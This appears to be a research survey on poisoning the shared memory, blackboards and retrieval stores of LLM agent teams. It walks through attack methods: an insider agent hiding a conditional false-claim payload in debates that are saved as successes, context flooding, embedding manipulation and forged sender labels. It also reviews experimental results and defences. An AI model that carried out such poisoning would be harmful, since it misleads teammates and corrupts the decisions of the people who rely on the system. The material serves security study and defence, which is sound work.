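# Poisoning shared memory, scratchpads and blackboards in teams of language-model agents

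## How agent teams share state and what it means to poison it

Language-model agents increasingly work in teams, and they often cooperate by reading and writing shared information, such as a task board, a record of earlier jobs, a document library or a folder of files. Security researchers call it poisoning when an attacker gets a falsehood into this shared store, which can mislead every agent that later reads it, including agents started after the attack.

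### Agents, context windows and shared state

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) repeats the textbook definition of an agent as an autonomous entity that perceives its environment and acts on it to achieve goals. A language-model agent is a model plus the software that lets it perceive and act. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a calendar booking, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, and the loop repeats until the job ends.

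A model's context is the text it receives at each step, and the context window is the limit on how much text fits. Apart from what training left in its weights, the model has no other information to use. Yesterday's conversation has no effect today unless some software puts it, or a summary of it, back into the context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between jobs, calls an agent episodic if it takes a task, works, answers and resets. Its examples of agents that do keep information include a coding assistant that follows a project's conventions for weeks and a support agent that carries a case through many sessions and several operators.

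A small team can manage with messages alone, but ten agents that talk in pairs need up to 45 channels, and an agent that joins late has missed the earlier messages. Designers therefore give the team shared state, which is stored information that several agents read and at least one of them can change. Each stored item is called an entry. A new agent can read the earlier entries, and the team can use lessons from one job in the next without retraining the model. However, Nakamura and colleagues warn that a single board for all agents may fill each agent's context with irrelevant talk, which worsens results even for models with long contexts. A person or program therefore has to choose which entries each agent sees, and an attacker can try to influence that choice.

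Shared state comes in four main forms:

- A blackboard is a common workspace on which agents post partial results, plans and requests for the current task. Agents that arrange a meeting for ten people post what they learn as they go ("Priya can't do Tuesday morning") and read the other posts before they propose a slot.
- A shared memory is a store of records that the team keeps between tasks. Support agents save how they settled each complaint, and an agent with a similar complaint in March reads what another agent did in January.
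- A retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents, from which software copies the entries most similar to a query into an agent's context. An agent that books a business trip looks up the company's travel policy this way.
- Shared files and task queues are the plainest form. The agents of a coding team read one notes file in the project folder and take their next job from one list of tickets. Ding and colleagues treat such a list as a ledger of open commitments, and its typical fault is that an agent resumes a job that somebody has cancelled.

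Scratchpads can occur in any of the four. A scratchpad holds the notes an agent writes for its own later steps, such as what it tried, what came back and what it concluded. These notes are private until a second agent reads them, at which point they become shared state, regardless of what the designer intended. The same applies to the message history of a group chat.

### From Hearsay-II to present teams

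The blackboard is much older than language models. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that Erman, Hayes-Roth, Lesser and Reddy described in 1980, consisted of independent specialist modules called knowledge sources. They worked through a central store instead of sending each other messages. They posted hypotheses there about the utterance at different levels of abstraction (sounds, words, phrases), and a scheduler coordinated their turns. H. Penny Nii's two-part account in *AI Magazine* in 1986 treated the blackboard as a general model of problem solving. David Gelernter's Linda, from 1985, offered programmers a related device called the tuple space, a common memory where one process leaves a data item and another picks it up, without either having to identify the other.

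Today's agent teams have inherited both ideas. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) traces the "conversational floor" back to tuple spaces. Agents exchange messages on this floor while a convener agent manages the turns. Nakamura and colleagues list append-only event logs, jointly edited documents and searchable memories as other modern versions. Their testbed for trying out attacks has several boards instead of one, and a graph determines which agents belong to which board.

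Hearsay-II was designed to handle wrong posts. Its blackboard normally held rival hypotheses, and later evidence sorted them out. But a module's accidental error differs from an entry that an attacker wrote to survive that sorting. Unlike Hearsay-II's modules, language-model agents also post free prose, which can carry an instruction as easily as a fact. For example, "The supplier has changed banks, pay into the new account" contains both a factual claim and an instruction.

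### The life of an entry

Ding and colleagues describe the life of a stored item as a cycle of ten operations: observe, write, validate, organise, retrieve, act, update, forget, audit and roll back.

While a support agent is handling a delivery question, the customer falsely mentions that trade customers get refunds above €500 without a manager's approval. The agent answers the delivery question correctly, and the system saves the whole conversation because the case closed well. The route by which content gets into storage is the write path. Here it is the automatic saving of a successful case, but it could also be a direct post, an upload or an automatic summary. The store now contains a poisoned entry, which is one containing a falsehood or instruction that an attacker caused the system to store.

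A check at this point could stop the entry, but many systems have none. Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the operations they deal with (one work can count under several) and found 269 on retrieving and 200 on writing, compared with 87 on validating.

Overnight a program condenses the day's records. "A customer claimed that trade refunds need no approval" becomes "Trade customers: no approval needed for refunds above €500". The claim has lost its speaker. The record of who or what an entry came from, and of which earlier entries it rests on, is its provenance, and Ding and colleagues write that provenance is usually the first casualty of such condensing. In their model a well-kept entry has eight fields:

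- the content;
- the authority behind it;
- the users, tasks and times to which it applies;
- whether anyone may change it;
- its provenance;
- a link to the decisions it has influenced;
- its kind (evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment);
- a timestamp.

They say most memory systems explicitly represent only the first of these. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a worse version of the same loss. A note that a user authorised one database deletion at a certain time passes from one agent to another and becomes a general statement that the user has deletion privileges.

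Three weeks later a trade customer asks a different agent for €800 back. The store holds thousands of entries and the context has room for a few, so the software picks by similarity. An embedding model has turned every entry into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions; it now does the same with the query. The cosine similarity of a query *q* and an entry *e* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

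$$\cos(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{\|q\|\,\|e\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Top-*k* retrieval copies the *k* entries with the highest scores into the context.

In an example with two-number vectors, the query is (3, 4) and the memory holds three entries: A = (4, 3), B = (5, 0) and C = (−4, 3). All four vectors have length 5. A scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, B scores 15/25 = 0.60 and C scores 0, so with *k* = 2 the agent reads A and B. An attacker then adds D = (6, 8), which has length 10 and scores 50/50 = 1.00. The agent now reads D and A, and no longer reads B, which may have been the correct refund policy. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same, and it does not depend on whether an entry is true. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) attack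 a team whose basic memory uses *k* = 3 and gives every agent the same three records before the discussion starts, so one bad record is a large part of what the whole team knows about its past.

In the refund case, the false rule enters the second agent's context alongside the customer's request and the operator's instructions. The model generates its next step from all of this text, and nothing marks the rule as less reliable than the sentences around it, so the agent pays out €800. Saying that the agent "believes" the rule is shorthand for this process.

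It might not have. A second retrieved entry might have contradicted the rule, or the model might have worked out the right answer by itself. Ahn and Chang split an attack of this sort into storage, retrieval and influence, and all of them have to succeed:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(influences the outcome, if retrieved)

With made-up values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.18. An attack can score low on this measure even when its content remains securely in the store.

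Finally, the agent logs its work: "€800 refunded to trade customer, no approval required, case closed." This is a derived entry, meaning its author relied on an earlier entry. The store now holds two entries that agree, and a third agent that retrieves both may well treat the second as confirmation of the first. If an engineer deletes the original rule, the log entry remains in the store.

### Who the attacker may be

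Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 197 works on the security of agent teams and sorted attackers by whether they start outside the system, at the user's interface, inside the team, or in control of the infrastructure. For shared state, these positions differ mainly in which write paths they give the attacker.

An attacker who can only write outside documents, such as web pages or e-mails, has the least control. The attacker chooses the text but has to wait for an agent to read it and for the software to save it, and may never learn whether either happened. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a search tool that returns a page with a planted instruction, which passes unfiltered into the agent's notes and then into lasting memory.

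If the system saves conversations, users can write to its memory just by talking to it, as in the refund case. They can also read the replies, rephrase, try again, and steer the conversation towards the subject where they want the false entry to turn up later.

A team member can post directly to the blackboard, and its contributions go into the records of finished work, but it cannot necessarily change the memory itself. The attacker in Ahn and Chang's study can act only through its own answers in the discussion. It cannot call the write function, edit stored records, control the search or change another agent's instructions. It does know in advance which tasks are coming, which is a generous assumption for a real attacker. An outsider can also use a document to take over an agent that was originally honest, then act from inside the team with that agent's permissions.

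An attacker with direct write access to the store can insert, alter and delete entries, and can also forge source labels and dates if the system keeps them as plain text. The attacker can manipulate retrieval scores too. Nguyen and colleagues describe adjusting a document numerically until its vector is as close as possible to those of frequent queries. They add that agents inspecting the retrieved text then can't see the corruption. That seems too strong to me as a general rule for false statements, because a falsehood must appear in the text to mislead anyone, and only the reason for its high rank is hidden.

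Yang and colleagues caution that an attacker's position alone does not determine what they can do. A team member whose posts disappear when the task ends may do less lasting harm than an outsider whose web page ends up in the index.

### Shared notes and group chats on the threat lists

Nguyen and colleagues wrote their catalogue for Crew Scaler in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute. They had a generative model reason through an 86-chapter description of agent software as an attacker would. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats, which an NVIDIA-certified specialist reviewed for plausibility. The published list has 193 items in nine categories, one of which is memory poisoning.

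Several items in the catalogue concern scratchpads. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the scratchpad is a running log of thoughts, actions and observations. The catalogue lists two ways to abuse it. An attacker can insert a line that the agent later treats as an established fact, or forge a line reporting that a certain tool succeeded at a certain task, so that the agent picks that tool again. If several agents share the log, the error affects all of them. Another item concerns teams of agents that test other software and share their notes to avoid repeating tests. Someone adds a note that test case 5 passed with 95% accuracy, and the other agents skip that test.

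The catalogue also covers group chats, such as those in the AutoGen framework. All agents in the chat read the same message history, so an early injection remains visible to every agent for the rest of the conversation. The history names each message's sender, but if an attacker can manipulate that name, a message from a hijacked research agent may appear to come from the security reviewer. The catalogue also includes LangGraph, another toolkit, which by default appends each new message and prunes nothing, so an early message stays until somebody explicitly clears it.

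These items are hypotheses. The catalogue reports no success rates for them, and a model instructed to find threats will list some whether or not they are real. Nearly every item also ends by claiming that a single agent would not have the problem. This is doubtful for scratchpads, because a single agent can be misled by notes it saved earlier and reloaded. The list is more useful as an inventory of write paths that a designer might overlook than as a guide to which attacks work.

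### What changes when the falsehood stays

A live-message attack misleads other agents only through messages in the current task and leaves nothing in storage for later tasks. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, separating message transfer between agents from state propagation, in which information from one interaction is stored and later affects another agent or another run.

When agents talk live, the reader can ask where a claim comes from, and a third agent can object. Ahn and Chang's attack relies on the loss of these checks. A claim made in discussion belongs to an identifiable member whom the others can challenge, but the same claim in the record of a solved task looks like the team's own successful experience. An agent that reads the record may have started long after the attacker left, so it has nobody to question. If a summary has dropped the source, the agent also can't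 tell that the claim came from a particular member.

The stored falsehood also has more chances to mislead the team than a live message, which can work in only one task. With the made-up figures from above, 0.5 for retrieval and 0.4 for influence, an entry already in the store misleads the team in one relevant task out of five. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it misleads the team at least once in ten relevant tasks is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The real figure is lower because tasks are rarely independent, and a claim that fails to mislead a model once will tend to fail again.

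A blackboard that the system wipes after each task is closer to the live case, although one post can reach the whole team at once. Sharing also helps defenders. *Sentinel Agents* observes that the openness that exposes every agent to an injected instruction also lets the agents check each other. A store also preserves evidence that would be lost with an unlogged message.

After a live-message attack, recovery inside the team can be as simple as ending the task. The agents' contexts disappear and the next task starts clean, although this doesn't reverse any payment already made. A poisoned entry in shared memory is still there when the next task starts. Somebody has to find the entry, then the summaries and logs based on it, then the decisions agents made from those, and the customer still has the €800. Few methods of repair exist. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 27 offer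 any rollback mechanism. They describe their collection as a map of the field and not a census, but Yang and colleagues also found that recovery had been studied much less than spread. A team that has found one false entry still has to work out what else it must find, and how to tell that the falsehood won't return the next time an agent reads the store.

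## False posts on a task blackboard

A blackboard used for a single task gives an attacker little time, but researchers can measure the harm precisely by giving the team a problem whose best answer they already know. Terrarium, the multi-board testbed that appeared in October 2025, takes this approach.

### Ten agents and fifteen meetings

In the scheduling task, ten agents arrange fifteen meetings in a working day of ten one-hour slots. Each meeting has up to four attendees, one of whom owns it, and only the owner's agent can set the time. About 30% of the meetings are on Zoom, and the rest are in buildings some minutes apart. Each agent starts with its own person's preferred slots and most important meetings, and has access to the other attendees' preferences only after their agents post them.

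The team earns a point for every attendee who prefers the chosen slot, and further points for every attendee who can actually be there, given clashes, priorities and travel time. Computer scientists call this a distributed constraint optimisation problem: several parties each control some of the choices, and a joint score depends on how the choices fit together. The researchers know everyone's preferences, so they can compute the score *F* of any timetable and search for the best and worst ones. They then rescale the result:

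$$F_{\text{norm}}=100\times\frac{F-F_{\min}}{F_{\max}-F_{\min}}$$

If the worst timetable scores 10 and the best 60, a timetable with 50 points gets a normalised score of 80.

Terrarium has a separate board for each group of agents whose choices affect the same part of the score. An agent reads and posts only on the boards it belongs to. A false post therefore reaches one group first, though any member may repeat it on another board. Agents take turns reading and posting during a planning phase, then the owners book their meetings during an execution phase. The boards are append-only logs, so new posts go at the end and old ones don't change.

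### How much the false posts cost

The developers tried two ways of corrupting the discussion, with all agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a lightweight OpenAI model. One attack turns a team member into an adversary that can alter messages on its own board and communicate its own preferences. The other comes from an outsider who has compromised the communication channel and can poison any board. Each condition covers the same 30 random set-ups, and the 2025 results were as follows:

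| Condition | Normalised joint score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8 ± 9.0 | |
| One adversarial agent | 81.7 ± 9.6 | 0.1 |
| One poisoned communication | 80.8 ± 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Two poisoned communications | 80.6 ± 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Three poisoned communications | 79.1 ± 5.4 | 2.7 |

The developers call these losses not significant. Yet they also write that one adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, and their own figures don't support that. They measure misalignment mainly by the drop in joint score, which is 0.1 points here. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 30 runs, the standard error of that difference is

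$$\sqrt{\frac{9.0^2}{30}+\frac{9.6^2}{30}}\approx 2.4$$

A 95% interval for the loss then runs from about −4.6 to 4.8 points, so the data are consistent with no harm from the adversary and with a loss of nearly five points. With three poisoned communications the interval is about −1.1 to 6.5, which still includes zero. Comparing the same set-up with and without the attack would be more sensitive, but the published averages don't allow it. The developers also see a clear correlation between the number of poisoned communications and the damage. The averages do fall as that number rises, but three averages this noisy are weak evidence of a trend.

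Without any attack, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano lowers the score to 72.8. This 9-point drop is more than three times the drop caused by the strongest attack.

Terrarium's results don't establish that false posts are harmless. In its released code, the attacks insert a prepared text that doesn't adapt to the conversation, so they are a poor test of well-aimed lies. The developers also exclude runs in which agents leave some of their choices unmade, a problem they noticed with smaller models. If an attack caused such failures, the average would miss them. The joint score is also insensitive to targeted harm. Fifteen meetings with at most four attendees each give at most 60 attendances, so a lie that keeps one person out of one meeting barely changes the total, even if missing it matters a lot to that person.

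*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, supports this last point. Several adversaries repeated one false claim in the scheduling task, for example that a particular agent was away all week. The other agents again ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Their acceptance of the claim rose roughly linearly with the number of adversaries repeating it, for most arrangements of who could talk to whom, while the joint score changed much less. When each adversary chose a different victim, the score suffered more, but the agents believed the individual claims less. Belief often stayed low where every agent was at most two steps from every other, since honest agents could check a claim with a near neighbour. This check is less effective against a lie repeated in several posts, because the neighbours may be repeating it too.

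These results come from small teams doing well-defined tasks. *ORBIT* (2026), a newer framework for testing agent teams, lists the testbed as the closest security-focused work but notes that it is restricted to blackboards and lacks rich interactive computing environments. An agent that can run programs can act on a false post in more ways than one limited to actions such as booking a room.

### Flooding a board

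Another attack on the same testbed works by overloading the agents' context rather than deceiving them. A hostile agent adds a large block of filler to its post, and the software copies the whole board into the context of the agents that read it. Once the text exceeds the context window, the model service returns an error instead of a reply. The developers counted such an error as a success, and the attack succeeded in all 30 runs.

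Filler only has to be long, whereas a false post has to compete with the other posts and with what the agent reading it already knows about its own user's calendar. The developers found that the attack cost a fraction of what the scheduling did, and that this fraction shrank as more agents took part, presumably because one long post enters many agents' contexts.

Flooding is also much easier to notice than a false post. When flooding causes an error, the operator knows straight away that something has broken, whereas a timetable made slightly worse by a false post still looks normal. A cap on the length of posts would stop most filler, but not a short false post such as "Priya is away all week".

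If filler on an append-only board makes an agent fail, restarting the agent doesn't help if the software loads the same board again. Somebody has to change which posts it loads. Dropping the oldest posts when space runs out can help the attacker, because those may be the honest posts in which people stated when they were free.

### Both versions stay in view

Suppose an adversary posts that Priya is away all week, and Priya's agent replies that she is in the office. On an append-only board both posts remain, so an agent that reads the full board has to choose which to believe. The order of the posts is a poor guide, because if agents trusted the most recent post, the adversary would only need to post again.

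The same thing happens without an attacker. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examined the notes a single agent kept while working out the rules of unfamiliar games. The agent added corrections further down and never removed the claims they corrected. In one game, the notes first correctly described the player with a two-cell model, but a later section, headed as a key correction, wrongly gave a one-cell model instead. Both stayed in the file, 65 lines apart, and neither was marked as withdrawn. Anyone reading only the later section would have picked up the error.

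Append-only storage still helps defenders, because an attacker can't erase honest posts or delete a false one after it has worked. *MemLineage* (2026), a design for securing agent memory, keeps this advantage while allowing withdrawals. To withdraw an entry, the system appends a signed "tombstone" that names the entry and gives the reason, and the original stays in the log as evidence. But a tombstone protects agents only if the software leaves withdrawn entries out of their contexts. If it copies in the whole log, the agents still receive the false text, along with a notice that it is false.

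If posts on a board can't be withdrawn, agents need some way to settle contradictions. Nakamura and colleagues recommend checking important claims against shared state instead of trusting other agents' messages, and report that claim verification significantly reduced the spread of misinformation in *Colosseum*. In Priya's case, this could mean looking at her calendar. But the check is only as reliable as the calendar, so an attacker who can also write to the calendar can get a false claim past it.

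### When the route changes and when the answer changes

A joint score measures only the end result, and a false entry may disrupt a team's work considerably without changing that result. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) recorded both the disruption and the result in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their team of agents has specialists for tables, documents, images, audio, computation, fact-checking and the final write-up, which communicate only through a shared workspace. A coordinator checks the workspace and picks the next agent, which reads the relevant entries and writes its result back.

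Mazhar and colleagues took 32 questions with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants, and ran each one normally and then again with damaged information. They mostly changed what the agents had extracted from the file, as a faulty parser might, rather than the file itself. In tables they swapped columns, changed units or put symbols into number cells. In documents they altered figures, shuffled paragraphs or removed sections. They also blurred or watermarked images and added noise to recordings. The agents, instructions, tools and random seeds stayed the same within each pair. They analysed 614 pairs of runs across GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B.

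To compare two runs, the researchers reduced each logged event to a short signature. For a routing decision this was the agent that the coordinator picked, and for a tool call it was the tool, the operation and whether the call worked. The wording of messages dropped out. They then counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of signatures into the other (the edit distance, ED) and divided by the length of the longer sequence:

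$$d=\frac{\text{ED}(S,\tilde S)}{\max(|S|,|\tilde S|)}$$

Here *S* is the sequence of events from the clean run and *S̃* is the sequence from the damaged run. If the clean run has three events and the damaged run has the same three in order plus six new ones, the distance is 6/9, or about 0.67. Repeated clean runs on 20 of the tasks had a median distance of 0 and a mean of 0.05, so random variation between runs explains little of a large distance.

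Across all damaged runs, the results fell into four groups:

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same route | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different route | 40.3% | 39.9% |

The route changed in 80.2% of runs and the answer in 55.2%. The answer was more likely to change when the team kept its route (about 77% of those runs, 15.3/19.8) than when it changed it (about half, 39.9/80.2). The correlation between the two changes is about −0.22.

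Two of the cases suggest why. When symbols in the number cells of a spreadsheet interfered with the usual parsing, the team took nine steps instead of three, repeating calculations and fact-checks, but reached the same answer as it had without the symbols. When an image had a watermark, the same agents ran in the same order with the same tools as they had without it, but the final list of fractions lacked some entries. Agents seem to run extra checks, some of which succeed, when the damage looks wrong, but not when it looks plausible. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the kinds of damage also differ in how much information they destroy.

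This pattern makes errors, retries and token use poor signals for monitoring. Runs that kept the same route but changed the answer used about as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as clean runs. Runs that took a detour and returned to the same answer used a median of 1.5 times as many. An operator who investigates only runs with high token use would look into many harmless detours and miss the failures that leave the route unchanged.

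Mazhar and colleagues count a damaged run as recovered when it gives the same answer as the clean run, even if it took another route. A recovered run can therefore still be wrong, because the clean run's answer may be wrong. The definition also doesn't require anyone to correct the damaged entry, so a team can work around it and leave it in the workspace for the next reader.

The percentages aren't attack success rates either, since nobody designed the damage to persuade an agent of a particular falsehood. An attacker would aim for damage that goes unnoticed. The researchers stress that the rates also depend on the set-up. Detours that led back to the clean answer made up 48.6% of runs with GPT-5-mini but 35.4% with LLaMA-3.1-70B.

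### No second task

Neither experiment follows a false entry into a later task. Terrarium limits each scheduling run to a single iteration, and Mazhar and colleagues compare separate pairs of runs on the same question. The studies therefore can't show whether a new agent would accept the false entry a week later, or whether a correction would last when the team used the same store again. The small losses on the scheduling boards are weak evidence about lasting memory, where Ahn and Chang found a much larger effect once a false claim entered the team's stored successes.

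The trace study comes closer to addressing repair because its logs record which earlier items each output depended on. An investigator can use them to list the derived entries that a damaged item may have affected. The logs don't automatically identify the original source, and the study leaves tracing the damage back to it for future work. The first point where two runs differ shows only when the damage became visible, which may be several normal-looking steps after it entered the workspace.

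*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) tests both temporary and lasting corruption. One experiment poisons the active conversation history, with no lasting store. Another poisons records that agents retrieve from a persistent memory, using 84 clean and 72 poisoned records and 228 test queries for each framework and random seed. A difference between the two success rates wouldn't isolate the effect of persistence, because the experiments use different similarity cut-offs for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing (0.62 for the conversation and 0.70 for the memory). Nearly half the records in the persistent store are also poisoned, a far larger share than an attacker with one false post would control.

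## A false claim planted in a team's record of past successes

To test the later effects of a false entry, researchers have to let one task end and start another. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with group chats in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*. They altered one agent's model to encode a false claim, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football, and trained it to back its arguments with plenty of evidence, real or not. Five agents then discussed the subject for three rounds. Afterwards, the other four agents gave the false answer 38–51% of the time on the CounterFact question set, depending on the model. Without any prompting, the same models gave it in at most 1.5% of cases.

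The researchers then split the chats into individual contributions, stored them in a retrieval index, and asked an honest agent the questions again without the chat in its context. With ten retrieved contributions, it gave the false answer 40–51% of the time. The false claim was therefore nearly as effective when retrieved as in the live chat, though this isn't a strict comparison, because many of the stored contributions came from agents that the liar had already convinced. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

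Ahn and Chang later gave a team the same false claim both live and through shared memory, and the stored version did far more damage. They call their attack MIMPA, for Multi-Agent Insider Memory Poisoning Attack.

### Ten ordinary questions and a target

Three agents, one of them malicious, run on the same model and debate a multiple-choice question in two rounds. In the first round, each agent answers alone and gives its reasons. In the second, each reads the other two answers and revises its own. The team's answer is the one that at least two agents choose in the second round, and a three-way split counts as wrong.

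The team answers ten questions before it reaches the target, the question the attacker wants it to get wrong. The shared memory starts empty. After each question, the system compares the team's answer with the answer key and saves the whole debate if the answer was right. Before each new question, every agent gets the three most similar saved debates in full, with a note that each comes from a verified success.

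The attacker knows all eleven questions in advance and chooses up to three earlier ones that resemble the target. On those questions it argues for the correct answer but attaches a passage, the payload, that is unrelated to the current question. The payload identifies the future target by its topic and conditions, presents the false claim as newer guidance that replaces what the agents know, and restricts the claim to the target so that the passage doesn't disturb the current debate. The team gets the question right, and the system saves the record with the payload inside.

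When the target comes up and the software retrieves the poisoned record, the malicious agent points out that the record fits the case and urges the others to follow it. Ahn and Chang call this triggering. The attacker knows which wrong option to promote but doesn't know the correct answer to the target.

The study used 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has reasoning questions with up to ten options, and agents can often work out the answer. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, here with two options each. MedMCQA has four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The main experiments ran on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model.

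The attack success rate is the share of targets on which the team switches to the attacker's chosen wrong answer, counting only targets that the team answers correctly without an attack. There are 83 such targets on MMLU-Pro, 83 on TruthfulQA and 67 on MedMCQA.

### The same claim, live and stored

| Attack success (%) | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim made live, nothing stored | 3.6 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
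| Poisoned record, attacker absent | 22.9 | 60.2 | 49.3 |
| Poisoned record, attacker present | 32.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

On MMLU-Pro these percentages correspond to 3, 19 and 27 of the 83 questions. Two live attacks from earlier research did no better than the live claim here. In one, the malicious agent argues stubbornly for the wrong answer, and in the other it inserts subtle errors. Neither got above 18.1% on any benchmark.

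The middle row is more striking because the voting rule favors an attacker that takes part in the target debate. Its own vote counts, so it needs to mislead only one honest agent. When it is absent, an honest agent takes its place, and the record has to mislead two of three. Yet the record alone beat the live claim by 19 to 42 percentage points.

The same rule complicates the comparison between the lower two rows, because part of the gain from the attacker's presence comes from an extra vote rather than persuasion. On MMLU-Pro, the gain could also be due to chance. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, the difference between 27 and 19 successes out of 83 has a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 23 percentage points.

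The live and stored versions also differed in wording. The live attacker had only the bare claim, whereas the full stored payload also identified the target and restricted the claim to it. Ahn and Chang tested how much this mattered by cutting down the payload in the retrieved records. With only the bare claim left in the record, and the attacker present to promote it, the success rate was 20.5% on MMLU-Pro, 56.6% on TruthfulQA and 55.2% on MedMCQA. These rates give the fairest comparison with the live claim, and they are still 17 to 43 points higher.

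Adding the description of the target raised success by 2 to 11 points, and adding the restriction raised it by another 10 to 16. Ahn and Chang suggest that the narrower claim is more persuasive because agents accept a special exception where they would dispute a general rule.

The attack success rate understates the harm done by the live claim. On MMLU-Pro, the live claim cut the team's accuracy from 83% to 72%, although the team gave the attacker's chosen answer on only three questions. Most of the other losses must be different wrong answers or split votes. The full stored attack did much more damage, cutting accuracy to 52% on MMLU-Pro, 16% on TruthfulQA and 12% on MedMCQA. Random guessing would score about 50% on TruthfulQA and 25% on MedMCQA.

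### From a saved record to a wrong answer

Ahn and Chang also report how often the attack got through each of its three stages. Storage succeeds if the system saves at least one debate with the payload in it. Retrieval succeeds if at least one of the saved payloads comes back for the target. Influence succeeds if the team then gives the chosen wrong answer. The product of the three rates is the attack success rate, which on MMLU-Pro gives:

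$$0.988\times0.866\times0.380\approx0.325$$

Of 83 questions, the system stored a payload for 82, the software retrieved one for 71 of those, and the team gave the wrong answer to 27 of those 71. All three steps therefore occurred for 27 of the 83 questions.

| Stage (%) | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 98.8 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Retrieval | 86.6 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Influence | 38.0 | 82.5 | 80.3 |

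The memory blocked almost none of the false text, so protection depended on the agents resisting it after they read it. How well they resisted varied a great deal by subject. Ahn and Chang's explanation is that agents can re-derive many MMLU-Pro answers and notice the conflict, while a false medical claim is hard to check by reasoning alone.

The transcripts show that an agent can calculate the right answer and still give the attacker's. On a net-price question, an honest agent that received the false claim live calculated $4,210.78 and attributed the attacker's $4,738.42 to an arithmetic error. With the poisoned record in its context, an honest agent also calculated $4,210.78, but chose $4,738.42 because the record matched the question. On TruthfulQA, an agent noted that nobody has reliably documented Marie Antoinette saying "Let them eat cake", then named her as the speaker.

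The advantage of questions whose answers agents could re-derive nearly disappeared on a second model, Google's Gemma4-31B. The full attack succeeded on 87.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 92.6% on TruthfulQA and 89.9% on MedMCQA. Gemma agents were better than gpt-5.4-nano agents at rejecting a teammate's live claim, which succeeded in at most 7.6% of cases, but much worse at rejecting the claim stored in the team's record. We can therefore infer little about how well a model resists false records from how well it resists a teammate's false claims.

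One possible reason for the difference on MMLU-Pro is that Gemma ran with its thinking mode off, while gpt-5.4-nano ran with low reasoning effort. Reasoning more before answering might help agents trust their own result. Ahn and Chang didn't vary the effort, so this is a guess.

### Does the credit come from the team's success?

Ahn and Chang think that a false claim in the record of a solved task gains credibility from that success, although a correct final answer doesn't show that the other statements in the debate are true.

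Their best evidence comes from measuring Gemma's confidence on the 255 targets that the team got right without an attack. They made each honest agent start its reply with an answer and recorded the probability that the model gave each option before it wrote any reasoning. With a poisoned record in memory, the attacker's answer had an average probability of 0.61 in the first round, before the malicious agent had spoken. In the second round, it rose to 0.86 if the malicious agent invoked the record and was 0.59 if no malicious agent took part. When the malicious agent made the claim live, without a poisoned record, the honest agents gave its answer a probability of 0.03 and the correct answer 0.97.

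These figures show that the stored text changes agents' answers early, but not that the label of success is the cause, because the stored and live claims differ in other ways. The stored claim is in the context before any honest agent answers, while the live claim arrives after both have answered and each can see that the other, who hadn't heard the claim either, chose something else. In the full attack, the honest agents also see the claim twice, once in the record and once from the malicious agent. Ahn and Chang didn't run the cleaner test of putting the same text in the same position with different labels, such as a failed attempt or an anonymous note.

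*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a related experiment. A tool result and an ordinary message differ in role, format and position, so a difference in their effects doesn't by itself show that the channel's authority is the cause.

Experiments that do vary the label have had mixed results. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt credited it to an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief, which fits the idea of inherited credit. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that the label made little difference on three models. It gave an agent wrong drafts for questions the agent had answered correctly on its own. With gpt-4o-mini, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 26.6% of cases when the draft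 came from a "teammate", 25.0% when it came from an "unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no source. But no draft was labelled as having already led to a success, so the result doesn't rule out Ahn and Chang's account.

Kwon (2026) argues in *Manufactured Confidence* that agents respond to confident phrasing. An agent had to grant or deny access requests, and its memory contained a false claim that an employee was an administrator. When the claim was stated flatly, all five models granted 81% of the requests. Crediting the claim to an official system changed nothing, and crediting it to a user made a clear difference for only one model. Adding "probably" to the claim lowered the rate to between 0 and 40%.

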